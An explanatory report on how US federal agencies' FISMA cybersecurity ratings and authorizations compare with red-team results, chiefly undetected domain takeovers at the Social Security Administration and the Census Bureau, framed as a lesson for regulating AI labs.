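# Federal cybersecurity ratings and red-team results: why agencies that pass audits are still penetrated, and what this means for regulating AI labs

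## What are federal security ratings, and what does a red team do?

The White House budget office (OMB) reports each year on how well agencies comply with federal information security law. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2014) gave the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, a score of 96 percent for fiscal year 2013. During that year's audit, outside auditors took control of the agency's Windows domain, the system that governs its Windows computers and user accounts, and nobody at the agency detected them (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Management Act*, 2013).

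A federal security rating is a yearly assessment of how well an agency runs its information security program. In the early 2010s, the rating was a compliance score, a percentage that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published for each large agency. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside agencies, now rate the program's maturity on a five-level scale, where Level 4 usually counts as "effective". Individual computer systems get a separate authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the system's remaining risk.

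A red team is a group of people who, with permission, imitate an attacker and try to reach some goal inside an organisation's live network. Its results are a different kind of evidence from a security rating. A regulator who wants to know whether AI developers protect their systems has to choose between the two or combine them. The US government has public records of both that go back more than a decade.

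### The law and the institutions

The ratings exist because of FISMA, a name shared by the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The second largely superseded the first, according to *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit arm. Both acts require every executive branch agency to run an agency-wide security program and have it independently evaluated each year.

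The 2002 act required evaluators to test a sample of systems and then assess the agency's *compliance* with the act and related policies. The 2014 act kept the sample testing but required evaluators to assess the *effectiveness* of the agency's policies, procedures and practices instead. The evaluators' methods may not have changed as much as the law did.

The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* requires the head of each agency to provide security protection in proportion to the harm a breach could cause, including on systems that contractors run for the agency. The head gives the chief information officer the authority to ensure compliance, and the chief information officer appoints a senior officer who has security as a primary duty. The agency's own security program must include risk assessments, written policies, staff training, incident procedures, a process for fixing known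 weaknesses, and plans for keeping systems running in an emergency. The agency must also run its own tests of the safeguards on every system in its inventory at least once a year.

The inspector general then checks the agency from outside its management. The U.S. Code's *Annual independent evaluation* (2023) lets the inspector general do the work in-house or choose an external auditor. Social Security's inspector general chose the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The evaluator may base the evaluation wholly or partly on existing audits. The evaluation has to cover only "a representative subset" of the agency's systems, so a large department's rating is based on a sample.

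OMB oversees federal agencies' security, sets the policy they must follow, and reports to Congress every year on how they are doing. The Department of Homeland Security administers the policy from day to day, largely through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The department can issue binding operational directives, which are orders that agencies must carry out against a known threat or weakness. Since an amendment of January 2021, the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* has also empowered the department to hunt for threats and vulnerabilities inside agency systems "with or without advance notice". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards and guidelines but does not enforce them.

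National security systems follow separate rules. These systems include intelligence systems, military command and control, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. NIST's standards apply only if the officials in charge of these systems agree, and the agency head, not the inspector general, chooses who evaluates them. The public ratings also only partly cover the Department of Defense, which the 2013 scores list as "N/A" at the request of its own inspector general. For military systems, the authorization to operate is usually a more useful official judgment than these ratings.

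### Controls and the authorization to operate

A control is a single required safeguard, such as multifactor authentication for remote logins or a regular review of access logs. Agencies take most of their controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. NIST issues its special publications as guidance, but a separate federal standard makes 800-53 mandatory for all federal systems except national security systems, as NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010) explains. Agencies still fit the controls to their own missions and circumstances, and NIST accepts that two agencies can comply in different ways.

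NIST counts a control as effective to the extent that it is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome for the system's security requirements. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the current instructions for inspectors general, includes this definition. An auditor can learn a good deal about implementation from documents and settings, but the outcome is harder to establish. Most controls are ultimately meant to make an attacker fail, and an auditor who has not seen anyone attack the system has to infer from other evidence whether the controls would work.

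To get permission to run a system, its owner takes it through a process called the Risk Management Framework, which NIST divides into seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The organisation settles who is responsible for what and how much risk it is willing to bear.
2. **Categorise.** Staff rate the system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm that a failure would do.
3. **Select.** They start from a standard set of controls for that level and tailor it. They may substitute an equivalent safeguard for one that does not fit, add others, and rely on controls that the wider organisation already provides.
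4. **Implement.** They put the controls in place and document how.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether the controls are present and working, and writes up the deficiencies.
6. **Authorise.** A senior official decides whether the system may operate.
7. **Monitor.** The agency keeps checking the controls, and the risks, for as long as the system runs.

In the sixth and decisive step, the authorizing official receives a package containing the security plan, the assessor's report and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and what the agency intends to do about them. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), only this official can accept the remaining risk, and the official cannot delegate that decision. NIST acknowledges that some risk always remains, and it asks the official to balance security against what the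 organisation needs the system to do. The official can insist on repairs first or accept a weakness, which then stays on record while the agency monitors it.

An authorization normally has an expiry date. The official may drop the date if the agency monitors the system well enough to support what NIST calls ongoing authorization, in which the official revisits the decision as new information comes in. Authorizations are common. For example, all 21 systems listed in the Social Security Administration's *2013 Annual FISMA Report* (2013) had one, including 16 of moderate impact and 5 of low impact.

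An authorization means that an official has judged a system's risk worth accepting, not that the system is secure. The official can properly sign for a system with a long list of known vulnerabilities if the agency needs it badly enough.

Older documents use the term "certification and accreditation" for the predecessor of this process. Certification was the technical check, and accreditation was the sign-off, roughly equivalent to today's authorization to operate. NIST thought this had become static and procedural, so in 2010 it turned the old process into the Risk Management Framework, which put much more weight on continuous monitoring and initially had six steps.

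### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and assumed breaches

Writers on federal security often use the names of tests loosely, but the differences between the tests affect what a result can prove. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though real engagements vary.

| Activity | What the testers start with | Who knows beforehand | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A range of network addresses, often with login details so that the software can read each machine's settings | The security staff, who commonly run it themselves | Known flaws and bad settings, machine by machine |
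| Penetration test | An agreed list of targets and dates, sometimes with network diagrams or accounts | The system's owners, and often the defenders | Whether weaknesses really let someone in |
| Red team | A goal, and a kind of attacker to imitate | A few trusted officials | Whether the team reaches the goal, and whether the defenders notice and respond |
| Assumed-breach test | An ordinary account or computer inside the network | Depends on the test | How far an intruder could get from there |

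A vulnerability scanner is software that works through network addresses, identifies what each machine is running and compares that with a catalogue of known flaws. An agency can repeat a scan every week at little cost. Scanners are bad at combining their findings, though. A scanner might list three flaws as separate and minor, while a person sees that an attacker could use the first to get into a server, the second to read a password stored there, and the third to log in to an administrator's account with that password.

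A penetration tester's job is to find such paths. Social Security's auditors did so in 2013 using a mix of software flaws, misconfigurations and restricted information. Auditors treat scanning and penetration testing as separate tasks. For example, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Security of the Social Security Administration's Wireless Networks* (2014) lists the vulnerability assessment and the penetration testing separately.

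*Is Social Security concealing IT risk?* (2016), an article in the trade publication FCW, described penetration testers as "outsiders who try to hack into agency systems". That description is accurate, but it could also fit a red team. A penetration tester tries to find as many ways into the agreed targets as possible, so that the owner can close them. A red team has an objective, such as copying a particular database, and may leave dozens of flaws unfound because it needs only one route.

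Red teams also work in secret. Only a few officials know about the exercise, and they can step in if it threatens to do damage. The others aren't told because defenders who know about a test will watch their screens more closely, and nobody will learn whether they would have caught a real intruder on an ordinary day.

In an assumed-breach test, the organisation gives the testers the access an attacker would have after, say, tricking one employee into opening a malicious attachment. The reasoning is that someone in a large workforce will eventually open one, so the testers' time is better spent on what happens next. They often seek a domain administrator account, which controls all the Windows computers and users in a network and usually gives its holder control of the whole network. Because "assumed breach" describes only the starting position, the test can be open, like a penetration test,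 or secret, like a red-team exercise.

A red team that starts inside a network has not shown that an outsider could get in. Grant Thornton described its work at Social Security as internal penetration testing, which normally means starting from a connection inside the network. FCW reported that in 2016 the agency's IT officials still maintained that no outsider had found a way in. The earlier takeovers are consistent with that claim, but they suggest that an outsider who did get in might have moved far through the network unobserved.

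### What counts as a gap

In the rest of this report, "gap" means that a test team successfully penetrated an organisation or system that, at about the same time, had an acceptable rating or a valid authorization. If an inspector general had already rated an agency "not effective" when testers broke in, the two results agree, and if anything the break-in supports the ratings.

This rule excludes many striking cases. GAO found that inspectors general rated only 7 of the 23 large civilian agencies effective for fiscal year 2020, and the share stayed between 22 and 30 percent from 2017 to 2020. In each of those years, more than two-thirds of these agencies were rated not effective by their own inspectors general. A list of federal agencies that test teams penetrated therefore proves very little unless it includes their ratings.

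A rating is best matched with a red-team test from the same fiscal year (October to September for the federal government), because networks change and a test from three years later may have attacked a rather different one. The two can also differ in scope, because a department's rating covers all of its offices, while the red team may have attacked only one.

Some gaps are more telling than others. The contradiction is most direct when an inspector general rates a program effective and a red team then takes over the network unnoticed. With an authorization to operate, the significance of a break-in depends largely on what the official knew. If the testers got in through a weakness already on the list of accepted risks, the assessment had worked, and any mistake lay in the official's judgement of how much the weakness mattered. If the weakness wasn't on the list, the assessment had missed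 it, which is a stronger reason to doubt assessments. Social Security in 2013 meets the definition of a gap, since the agency received its high score and had its network taken over in the same year. The case is less clear-cut, though, because the auditors who took over the domain also declared a "significant deficiency" in the agency's security, so they at least did not treat the high score as proof that the network was safe.

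## How is a rating calculated, and what does it leave out?

Before agencies' cybersecurity ratings were percentages, they were letter grades. In the 2000s, a House of Representatives oversight committee used agencies' yearly FISMA reports to grade them from A to F, and it gave the government as a whole a D-plus for 2005 and a C for 2007. The committee awarded points for what agencies and their inspectors general had written and did no testing of its own.

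### The compliance score

For fiscal year 2013, inspectors general judged their agencies' security programs on 99 attributes in 11 areas, including configuration management (keeping machines on approved settings), incident response, remote access and security training. In each area, they decided whether the agency had a program and then whether particular elements of it were in place.

OMB wrote that it computed the scores from the number of areas with deficiencies, but it gave no formula. The scores are consistent with the percentage of the 99 attributes that each agency met. They can't be the percentage of the 11 areas without deficiencies, because a single deficient area would have lowered a score to 91 percent, and five agencies scored between 96 and 99. If OMB did count attributes, an agency with 96 percent fell short on four, and its score would have been the same whichever four they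 were.

The average score across 23 large agencies was 76 percent, the same as the year before. Six agencies scored above 90 percent and six below 65. Ten agencies had a program in every area, but their inspectors general still found things to improve.

Having a program is a fairly weak test. GAO's *Mixed Progress in Implementing Program Components* (2013) examined the questions for fiscal year 2012, which covered the same 11 areas. Many of them recorded only whether an agency had established a program, and left inspectors general no way to report how well it worked. GAO found some odd results:

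- One inspector general answered that the agency had a process for fixing known weaknesses, and that it was effective and timely. The same inspector general's audit found 4,377 weaknesses that the agency had not fixed.
- Another reported that software scanning was fully implemented. The systems in that inspector general's own evaluation all had the capability, but the agency was not fully scanning any of them.

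The scanning answer was literally true, since the agency had the tools. The first answer is harder to defend, and better questions might not have prevented it. GAO chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem was.

### What agencies reported about themselves

OMB's report for fiscal year 2013 also contains a figure of 81 percent, which is easy to confuse with the 76 percent from the inspectors general. The 81 percent figure is an average across 16 security capabilities, such as the share of portable devices with encryption and the share of user accounts that require a smartcard. Agencies supplied most of the data themselves.

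This self-reported average rose from 73 to 81 percent in a year, while the inspectors general's average did not change. The two averages cover different things, so both could be right. But OMB attributed part of the largest increase, from 53 to 79 percent for remote-access authentication, to a change in the wording of the question. Agencies could also lose points by learning more about their own networks. The figure for encrypted portable devices fell from 90 to 84 percent in a year when agencies reported almost half a million more devices, many of them unencrypted.

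One of the 16 capabilities is measured by something close to a real attack. Agencies ran controlled penetration tests and reported the share of test events their own security staff detected. The average across the 21 large agencies that ran tests was 73 percent, up from 63 percent a year earlier. Half of the large agencies reported 99 percent or better. If the 73 percent is a simple average, the rest must have averaged below 50 percent.

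The claims of 99 percent deserve some suspicion. Each agency sponsored its own tests, and OMB described no common standard for how difficult or stealthy they had to be. Defenders often know a penetration test is under way. The metric also counts events, so a noisy network scan could count as much as the quiet theft of an administrator's password, and security staff could detect 99 events out of 100 while missing the one that gave the testers control.

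Agencies' chief information officers still report on penetration tests and similar checks. In GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), 15 of 24 chief information officers' offices said the metrics for these checks had no specific targets. An agency can therefore report a poor test result without missing a target.

### The maturity rating

The maturity rating replaced the compliance score after the 2014 act told evaluators to assess effectiveness. Inspectors general now place each part of a program on a five-level scale:

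| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policies, and staff react to problems as they arise |
| 2 | Defined | The agency has written policies but does not follow them consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks good measures of whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and uses the results to make changes |
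| 5 | Optimized | The practices are routine throughout the agency, which updates them regularly as threats and technology change |

OMB regards Level 4 as an effective level of security. Level 4 requires an agency to measure how well its security works and act on the results, but the general definition doesn't specify how good those results must be. An agency could meet that definition with a mediocre detection rate if it tracked the rate and was trying to raise it.

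For fiscal year 2025, inspectors general assessed agencies on 25 metrics grouped into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Twenty were core metrics, which they assess every year, and five were supplemental metrics on governance, data inventories and equipment monitoring. Evaluators used the same April 2025 metrics document for fiscal year 2026, as in the *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) from the Treasury Office of Inspector General (OIG).

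OMB's instructions for fiscal year 2025, which CISA hosts on its website, lead from the metrics to a verdict as follows:

1. The inspector general gives each metric a level from 1 to 5, using a written description of what each level requires.
2. The inspector general averages the metrics in each function, keeping core and supplemental metrics apart. Nobody rounds the averages automatically, so a 3.6 stays a 3.6.
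3. The average of the function scores gives a number for the whole program.
4. The inspector general decides whether each function, and the program overall, is effective. OMB wants the core metrics to matter most. The inspector general should also consider other evidence, including penetration tests, security incidents during the year and progress on earlier recommendations.

In the fourth step, the inspector general judges whether the program is effective. An inspector general may call a program effective below Level 4 if that suits the agency's mission, resources and risks, but must explain the decision in writing. In OMB's hypothetical example, the inspector general finds the identify function effective at 3.6 and the recover function not effective at 3.4. The program as a whole averages 3.3 and is rated not effective.

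The example isn't a very reliable guide to the arithmetic. The detect function's only supplemental metric scores 4 in one table, but the function's supplemental score is 2.0 in the next.

### How much does one failed metric matter?

Suppose a hypothetical agency is at Level 4 on 19 of the 20 core metrics but at Level 1 on the one for managing privileged accounts. Nobody reviews these accounts, and an intruder could take over the network by guessing the password to an old domain administrator account.

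| Function | Core metrics | All at Level 4 | Privileged accounts at Level 1 | Same failure, but supply-chain metric at Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Identify | 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Protect | 8 | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Detect | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Respond | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Recover | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Average of functions** | | **4.00** | **3.94** | **4.10** |

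The failure lowers the agency's overall score by 0.06 of a point. The protect function has eight core metrics, so losing three levels on one of them lowers the function's score by only 0.375, and the function counts for one-sixth of the total. The govern function has a single core metric, which covers risks from suppliers. If the agency improves by one level there, its overall score rises by 0.17 and ends up above the threshold, even though anyone who guesses the password can still get into the administrator account.

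Averaging assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Sometimes it does. For example, a security team that detects intruders quickly can limit the damage from a stolen password, but better management of suppliers won't do much to limit it.

The instructions give an inspector general who knew about the account plenty of room to rate the protect function, or the whole program, not effective. But someone has to find the account first. If it is on a system outside the year's sample, and the agency has a good policy for privileged accounts and follows it on the sampled systems, the metric might get a 4 and the account would not affect the average.

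OMB piloted a weighted formula in fiscal year 2025, without letting it affect ratings. The formula gave double weight to a group of eight "foundational" metrics, mostly on governance and on inventories of systems, hardware, software and data. OMB reasoned, sensibly, that an agency has to know what it owns before it can monitor it. But the formula would not have helped here, because the 16 remaining core metrics, including the one for privileged accounts, would together have counted for a third of the total. The invented agency would again have lost only 0.06.

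### What "effective" looks like today

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently received a good rating. According to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), the agency reached Level 4 on 19 of the 25 metrics for fiscal year 2025, and Level 4 overall. The auditors did not test for Level 5, so Level 4 was the highest score available. Because the other six metrics scored lower, any average of all 25 would be below 4, so the overall rating was partly a matter of judgement.

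The auditors interviewed staff, inspected documents and used one system, the agency's wide area network, as their sample for the system-level metrics. They also tested a tool meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the EPA by email, sending four messages with made-up personal information to an outside address. EPA staff knew about the test and were present. The tool blocked the first message, which contained obviously fake numbers, such as a Social Security number consisting only of 1s. It let the other three through, including one that carried some of the same fake numbers in an attachment.

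EPA OIG concluded that the protections for data leaving the network were not operating effectively after they failed on three of four test emails. The metric under which it reported the test stayed at Level 4. This was a narrow test of one tool, and the auditors also found that the protections for stored data worked. Nobody broke into anything, so this isn't a gap in the sense used here, but it shows that a control can be in place and fail an auditor's test without lowering the score.

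How many agencies get such a verdict is harder to say. For fiscal year 2022, GAO counted 8 of the 23 large civilian agencies as effective and 15 as not effective, slightly better than the year before. That count is now four years old and shouldn't be quoted as the current position. Later verdicts for individual agencies are mixed:

- USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025* gave the foreign aid agency a good verdict for the part of fiscal year 2025 named in its title.
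- SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*, an evaluation of the Small Business Administration, found that the agency had defined policies but did not implement them consistently, and fell short of OMB's standard.
- Treasury OIG's evaluation found the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council's program effective for the year to March 2026. The council is not one of the 23 large agencies.

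A handful of verdicts can't replace the government-wide count.

### Do the verdicts mean the same thing everywhere?

Under the recommended rule for fiscal year 2020, a program was effective if at least three of its five functions (there was no govern function yet) reached Level 4. Inspectors general could depart from the rule, and GAO's 2022 report on the ratings found that the guidance was unclear about when they should. The table shows how many functions each agency had at each level that year.

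| Agency | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Effective |
| EPA | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Effective |
| Homeland Security | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Effective |
| Justice, Labor and Interior (each) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not effective |

Justice, Labor and Interior had better function scores than Energy or the EPA but got a worse verdict. The three inspectors general who departed from the rule gave GAO different reasons. Energy's inspector general had considered all of the office's work that year and seen no systemic problems. The EPA's had decided that Level 3 was good enough and had not tested for higher levels. Homeland Security's had used raw metric scores that differed from the ratings in OMB's published report.

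GAO's second criticism was that a scale with only two ratings is imprecise. The Department of Justice needed only one more function at Level 4 to reach the threshold, while the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the government's human resources, had functions at Levels 1 and 2. Both were rated "not effective". A member of Congress who saw only the ratings would not know which agency needed more help.

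GAO recommended clearer guidance and an overall rating scale with more grades, and OMB rejected both. OMB argued that inspectors general need freedom to adapt their reviews to each agency, and that prescribing when they may do so could limit their independence. It also argued that more grades would not make the results clearer. Officials from the inspectors general's council added that a list of permitted exceptions would make evaluations more like compliance checks.

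This argument has some merit, because an inspector general who knows from other work that a network is weak should be able to overrule a good average. In all three of GAO's cases, though, the verdict was higher than the recommended rule would have produced. Inspectors general have since moved from the majority rule to averages, but they can still find a program effective when it scores below Level 4, and the overall verdict is still either "effective" or "not effective". Anyone comparing an "effective" verdict with a red-team result should therefore also look up the function scores.

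### What the agencies think

In GAO's 2024 report, 12 of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general said that the metrics do not always accurately evaluate whether a security program is effective. Officials at one agency described to GAO a hypothetical agency with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that do not. The agency could report that 90 percent of its systems use encryption, although fewer than 1 percent of its devices do.

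Some officials also thought the evaluations took effort away from more useful work. A Social Security official told GAO that if even one employee had not completed security training, the agency would count as non-compliant and have to spend resources fixing that rather than addressing what might be a greater risk. A USAID official said the time spent on FISMA left less for managing firewalls and responding to incidents.

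Yet officials at all 24 large agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO for its 2022 report that FISMA had made their security programs more effective. Fourteen said it had done so to a great extent and ten to a moderate extent, on a scale that also included "minimal" and "not at all".

Most of these officials run the programs, so they had some reason to report progress, and GAO asked for their opinions rather than measuring how agencies fared against attackers. But the benefits they described are believable. Officials at ten agencies valued having one standard set of requirements, and others said that a legal obligation helped them get security work done. The Social Security official said that FISMA had made it easier to get management to agree to more security work.

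## Which well-rated civilian agencies were penetrated?

The Social Security Administration is the best-documented case. In each fiscal year from 2011 to 2013, auditors from Grant Thornton took control of its Windows network, and nobody at the agency noticed. OMB gave the agency compliance scores of 98 percent for 2012 and 96 percent for 2013. There is much less evidence about other well-rated civilian agencies. A red team took over the Census Bureau's network in 2021 and 2022, but the bureau's department may not have been well rated.

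### Three takeovers in three years

The takeovers happened during computer testing for the yearly audit of Social Security's financial statements. Grant Thornton did the testing, and the inspector general also used the results for the FISMA evaluation.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2011 Evaluation of the Social Security Administration’s Compliance* (2011) found the agency's security program "generally consistent" with FISMA. Grant Thornton had reported a significant deficiency in the controls over financial data, but the inspector general decided that it did not count as one under FISMA, because the agency had other safeguards to make up for it, including firewalls, guards, closed-circuit television and intrusion detection systems.

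The inspector general's later audits show that Grant Thornton had taken over the Windows network undetected that same year. Intrusion detection, one of the safeguards behind the favourable verdict, had therefore just failed a test. The inspector general probably knew this, because Grant Thornton had finished its financial audit a week before the evaluation came out. The evaluation refers to software configurations that "increased the risk of unauthorized access".

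The agency had a similar, smaller failure that year. Its tool for automatically notifying the inspector general whenever staff lost personal information had the wrong email address, so the inspector general received no reports all year. The evaluation lists this as a weakness but still calls the incident-reporting program generally consistent with requirements.

In fiscal year 2012, Grant Thornton took control of the network again, by a different method, and obtained many records containing personal information. Managers argued that other controls reduced the risk. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that this time auditors found weaknesses in some of those controls too. For example, a contractor's employee could still get into agency buildings about a year after the agency judged the employee unsuitable for the job. The auditors also criticised the agency for doing too little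 penetration testing of its own. The inspector general now declared a significant deficiency under FISMA.

OMB defined this finding as a weakness so risky that the agency head and outside agencies must be notified and the weakness must be corrected immediately or almost immediately.

The third takeover went furthest. In its audit for fiscal year 2013, the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that the testers had gained control of two servers and the Windows domain and had reached the mainframe, the central computer that holds much of the agency's data. Grant Thornton linked the result to poor management of known flaws. Staff had not fully used an important scanning tool, and the agency had no comprehensive policy for ranking flaws and checking that they were fixed.

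In response, the agency corrected the specific flaws that the testers had used, wrote configuration standards for the software involved, and began to use more of the scanner's features. But it had corrected flaws after the previous year's test too, and the testers had still got through. Gale Stallworth Stone, the deputy inspector general, later gave Congress one explanation: the agency might fix a problem in one location and then find the same problem somewhere else.

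### How a takeover fitted into a score of 96

Grant Thornton also answered the questionnaire behind the 2013 score. It said yes to all 11 questions about whether the agency had a program, and no to six of the more detailed ones. Four were about finding and fixing flaws and bad settings. The other two were about staff with more access than they needed and accounts that stayed open after people left.

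None of the six concerned detection. One question was whether the agency had "sufficient incident monitoring and detection coverage" in accordance with government policies. The auditors answered yes without comment, in the same report where they described their third undetected takeover. They may have read the question narrowly, since an agency can have all the monitoring that policy requires and still miss an attack.

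The takeover does appear in the questionnaire, in a comment on the question of whether the agency checked its machines against approved settings. The answer to that question was also yes.

The score also can't have been a plain count of the 99 attributes, because the six negative answers would have given the agency 94 percent. OMB's formula must have produced a slightly higher score.

Social Security scored 96 percent, which was 20 points above the average and fifth among the 23 agencies that received a score. The summary of the audit showed that the agency's security was seriously deficient, but OMB's table of scores has only a column for each of two years and none for significant deficiencies. Anyone who read only the table would have thought the agency's security was among the best in government.

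The 2012 and 2013 results are better evidence against the score than against the audit, because the auditors found the problem, described it and gave it their most serious label. The audit is harder to defend for 2011, because the inspector general's overall conclusion was also favourable.

### The Homeland Security test of August 2015

In August 2015, the Department of Homeland Security tested the Social Security Administration's network at the agency's request. Most public information about the test comes from a May 2016 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Social Security Administration* (2017).

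In the first part of the test, Homeland Security's team could not get in through Social Security's public-facing systems. Robert Klopp, the agency's chief information officer, said that its regular auditors had also failed to break in from outside. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman and a persistent critic of the agency, acknowledged both results.

The agency then gave the team access to the internal network. Will Hurd, who chaired the subcommittee on information technology, said the testers had gained higher privileges and taken control of the entire system. Chaffetz said they had seen and copied personal information, and had got randomly generated data out of the network. Klopp disagreed on the last point. He said testers could sometimes move around but "can't get things out", so the agency would let them take another step.

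Chaffetz also said testers had spent three days in the network without the agency noticing. He didn't make clear whether he meant Homeland Security's team or the auditors' own. He wrongly called it the first time testers had gone completely undetected. Grant Thornton had reported three undetected takeovers by 2013.

The test left out the mainframes, which held most of the agency's 127 major application databases. According to a passage Chaffetz read from Homeland Security's report, Social Security's staff were apprehensive about rigorous testing because the mainframe was in a "fragile operating posture". Homeland Security agreed not to test it because doing so might bring it down, and described the fragility itself as a major vulnerability. Federal News Network's *Frustrated House committee slams SSA’s cyber protection programs* gives the same passage but attributes the apprehension to Homeland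 Security's staff. The transcript is probably right, since Chaffetz had already attributed the worry to Social Security in his opening statement.

Homeland Security's report contained about nine recommendations. Marti Eckert, the chief information security officer, told the committee that the agency had acted on them and fixed the specific vulnerabilities. She could not tell Hurd how many of the vulnerabilities had been critical.

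The inspector general's office did not get a copy of the report until two or three days before the hearing. Agency staff had briefed the office in September 2015, but Stone said the briefing had suggested that no personal information was involved. Her office learned that a written report existed only when committee staff mentioned it. Carolyn Colvin, the acting commissioner, called this an oversight. Eckert said the agency shared more than 1,100 items with its auditors, but not necessarily every report.

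Stone said that her office already knew about the weakness, because her own contractors had also reached personal information in their tests, but that it had not known about the report. Her office had yet to study the report closely, and planned to check it for inconsistencies with the briefing and share it with the auditors. The office had already issued its evaluation for fiscal year 2015 without reading this test, the most recent outside test of the agency's defences, because the agency had not shared it, perhaps by accident.

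### Did it matter that the agency let the testers in?

Klopp's main defence was that the testers succeeded only with the agency's help. "They do it when we let them in or we turn off our defenses," he told the committee. He and Colvin also argued that a good test should produce a list of weaknesses, since the agency wanted testers to find them.

The second argument is fair. An agency can avoid an embarrassing red-team report by never inviting a red team, and Hurd praised Social Security for bringing in outsiders. A regulator that counts every red-team break-in as a failure will give the organisations it regulates a reason to ask for easier tests.

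The first argument is partly right. The results are weak evidence of whether an outsider could have got in, and the two failed attempts from outside count in the agency's favour. If the agency switched off some defences in 2015, that could also explain part of what the testers achieved afterwards. The committee did not print Homeland Security's report with the hearing, so readers can't check which defences were off or how much help the team received.

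But the argument doesn't cover the earlier tests. Grant Thornton's account of its 2013 takeover mentions no help from the agency beyond the internal starting point. An ordinary connection also gives much less access than control of the domain. Chaffetz pointed out that about 96,000 people already had internal accounts. Any of them might have been dishonest or had a password stolen. He went too far when he said insiders were "undoubtedly" moving around and taking data, since he offered only the tests as proof.

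The officials also relied on the agency's record. Klopp said that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever got in and taken data out without help. Eckert said much the same, but added that there were "no absolutes". This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency would have learned of a quiet intruder mainly through the same monitoring that had missed Grant Thornton three times.

Chaffetz said a man in Miami had used stolen identities to create 900 fraudulent online accounts and take $20 million. Klopp and Eckert replied that this was identity fraud, not a cyberattack. For comparing ratings with penetration tests, they were right, because the man used other people's details to get in through the normal login and did not take over any of the agency's systems.

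Eckert pointed to other official measures, saying that the agency met all nine of the government's priority cybersecurity goals and had no critical vulnerabilities on Homeland Security's exposure scorecard. Hurd thought it audacious to cite the goals after a test team had taken complete control of the system. But the scorecard and the test result could both be accurate, because a count of critical vulnerabilities doesn't measure what an attacker can do by combining less serious ones.

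### Did the yardstick change?

Social Security's score fell 12 points to 84 percent for fiscal year 2015. Eckert told Congress that the decline was partly due to a change in the scoring metrics. She also noted that the agency still ranked sixth of 24.

The agency had already complained about this in its response to the fiscal 2015 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. It pointed out that its score had gone down even though it had improved its controls by reducing the number of privileged accounts, extending its own penetration testing to attacks from outside, and increasing the use of smartcards.

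Some of the measures had indeed changed. The questionnaire had 10 areas instead of 11, and one of them, continuous monitoring, had moved to a five-level maturity scale. But most of the lost points were in risk management, and Grant Thornton explained those differently. It had added a second region to its sample and asked more questions about regional offices and the state offices that process disability claims. It learned that potentially more than 600 regional applications had not gone through the agency's security assessment process, and neither had the disability systems. As a result, many of the answers on risk management changed from yes to no.

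The agency replied that the regional applications were low risk and that almost 300 of them were things like spreadsheets and static web pages with no personal information. That is a reasonable objection to the figure of 600, but it's less convincing for the disability systems, which handle benefit claims and which Grant Thornton thought should count as major applications. The auditors added that they had been reporting security problems at the disability offices since 2004.

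The fall from 96 to 84 did not show that the agency's security had become worse, and it may well have improved. But the agency's explanation also makes the earlier scores look less reliable, because some of the unassessed applications existed before 2015, when the agency received higher scores while its auditors were examining fewer places.

*SSA's Compliance with FISMA for FY 2014*, by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that auditors again found all 11 programs generally consistent with requirements, found weaknesses in 8 of them, answered no to six detailed questions and declared a significant deficiency. By Chaffetz's figures, SSA scored 96 that year, the same as in 2013. The score later fell mainly because some systems had not been assessed, and the break-ins had little to do with it.

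The takeover in the August 2015 test somewhat contradicts the score of 84, which was good compared with other agencies, but it is consistent with the auditors' finding of a significant deficiency for the fourth year in a row. The test therefore counts as a gap between rating and result only if one goes by the score.

By the time of the hearing, Homeland Security was testing the agency again. Klopp said the team was finding some things harder than before and had also discovered new problems. The added difficulty would be progress, but the only account of it came from Klopp, who was responsible for the network.

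### The Census Bureau

From August 2021 to March 2022, the Department of Commerce's inspector general had a red team attack the Census Bureau, which is part of the department. The team failed to get through the bureau's outer defences. The bureau then gave the team access, and it reached a domain administrator account without being detected. The inspector general identified 11 weaknesses.

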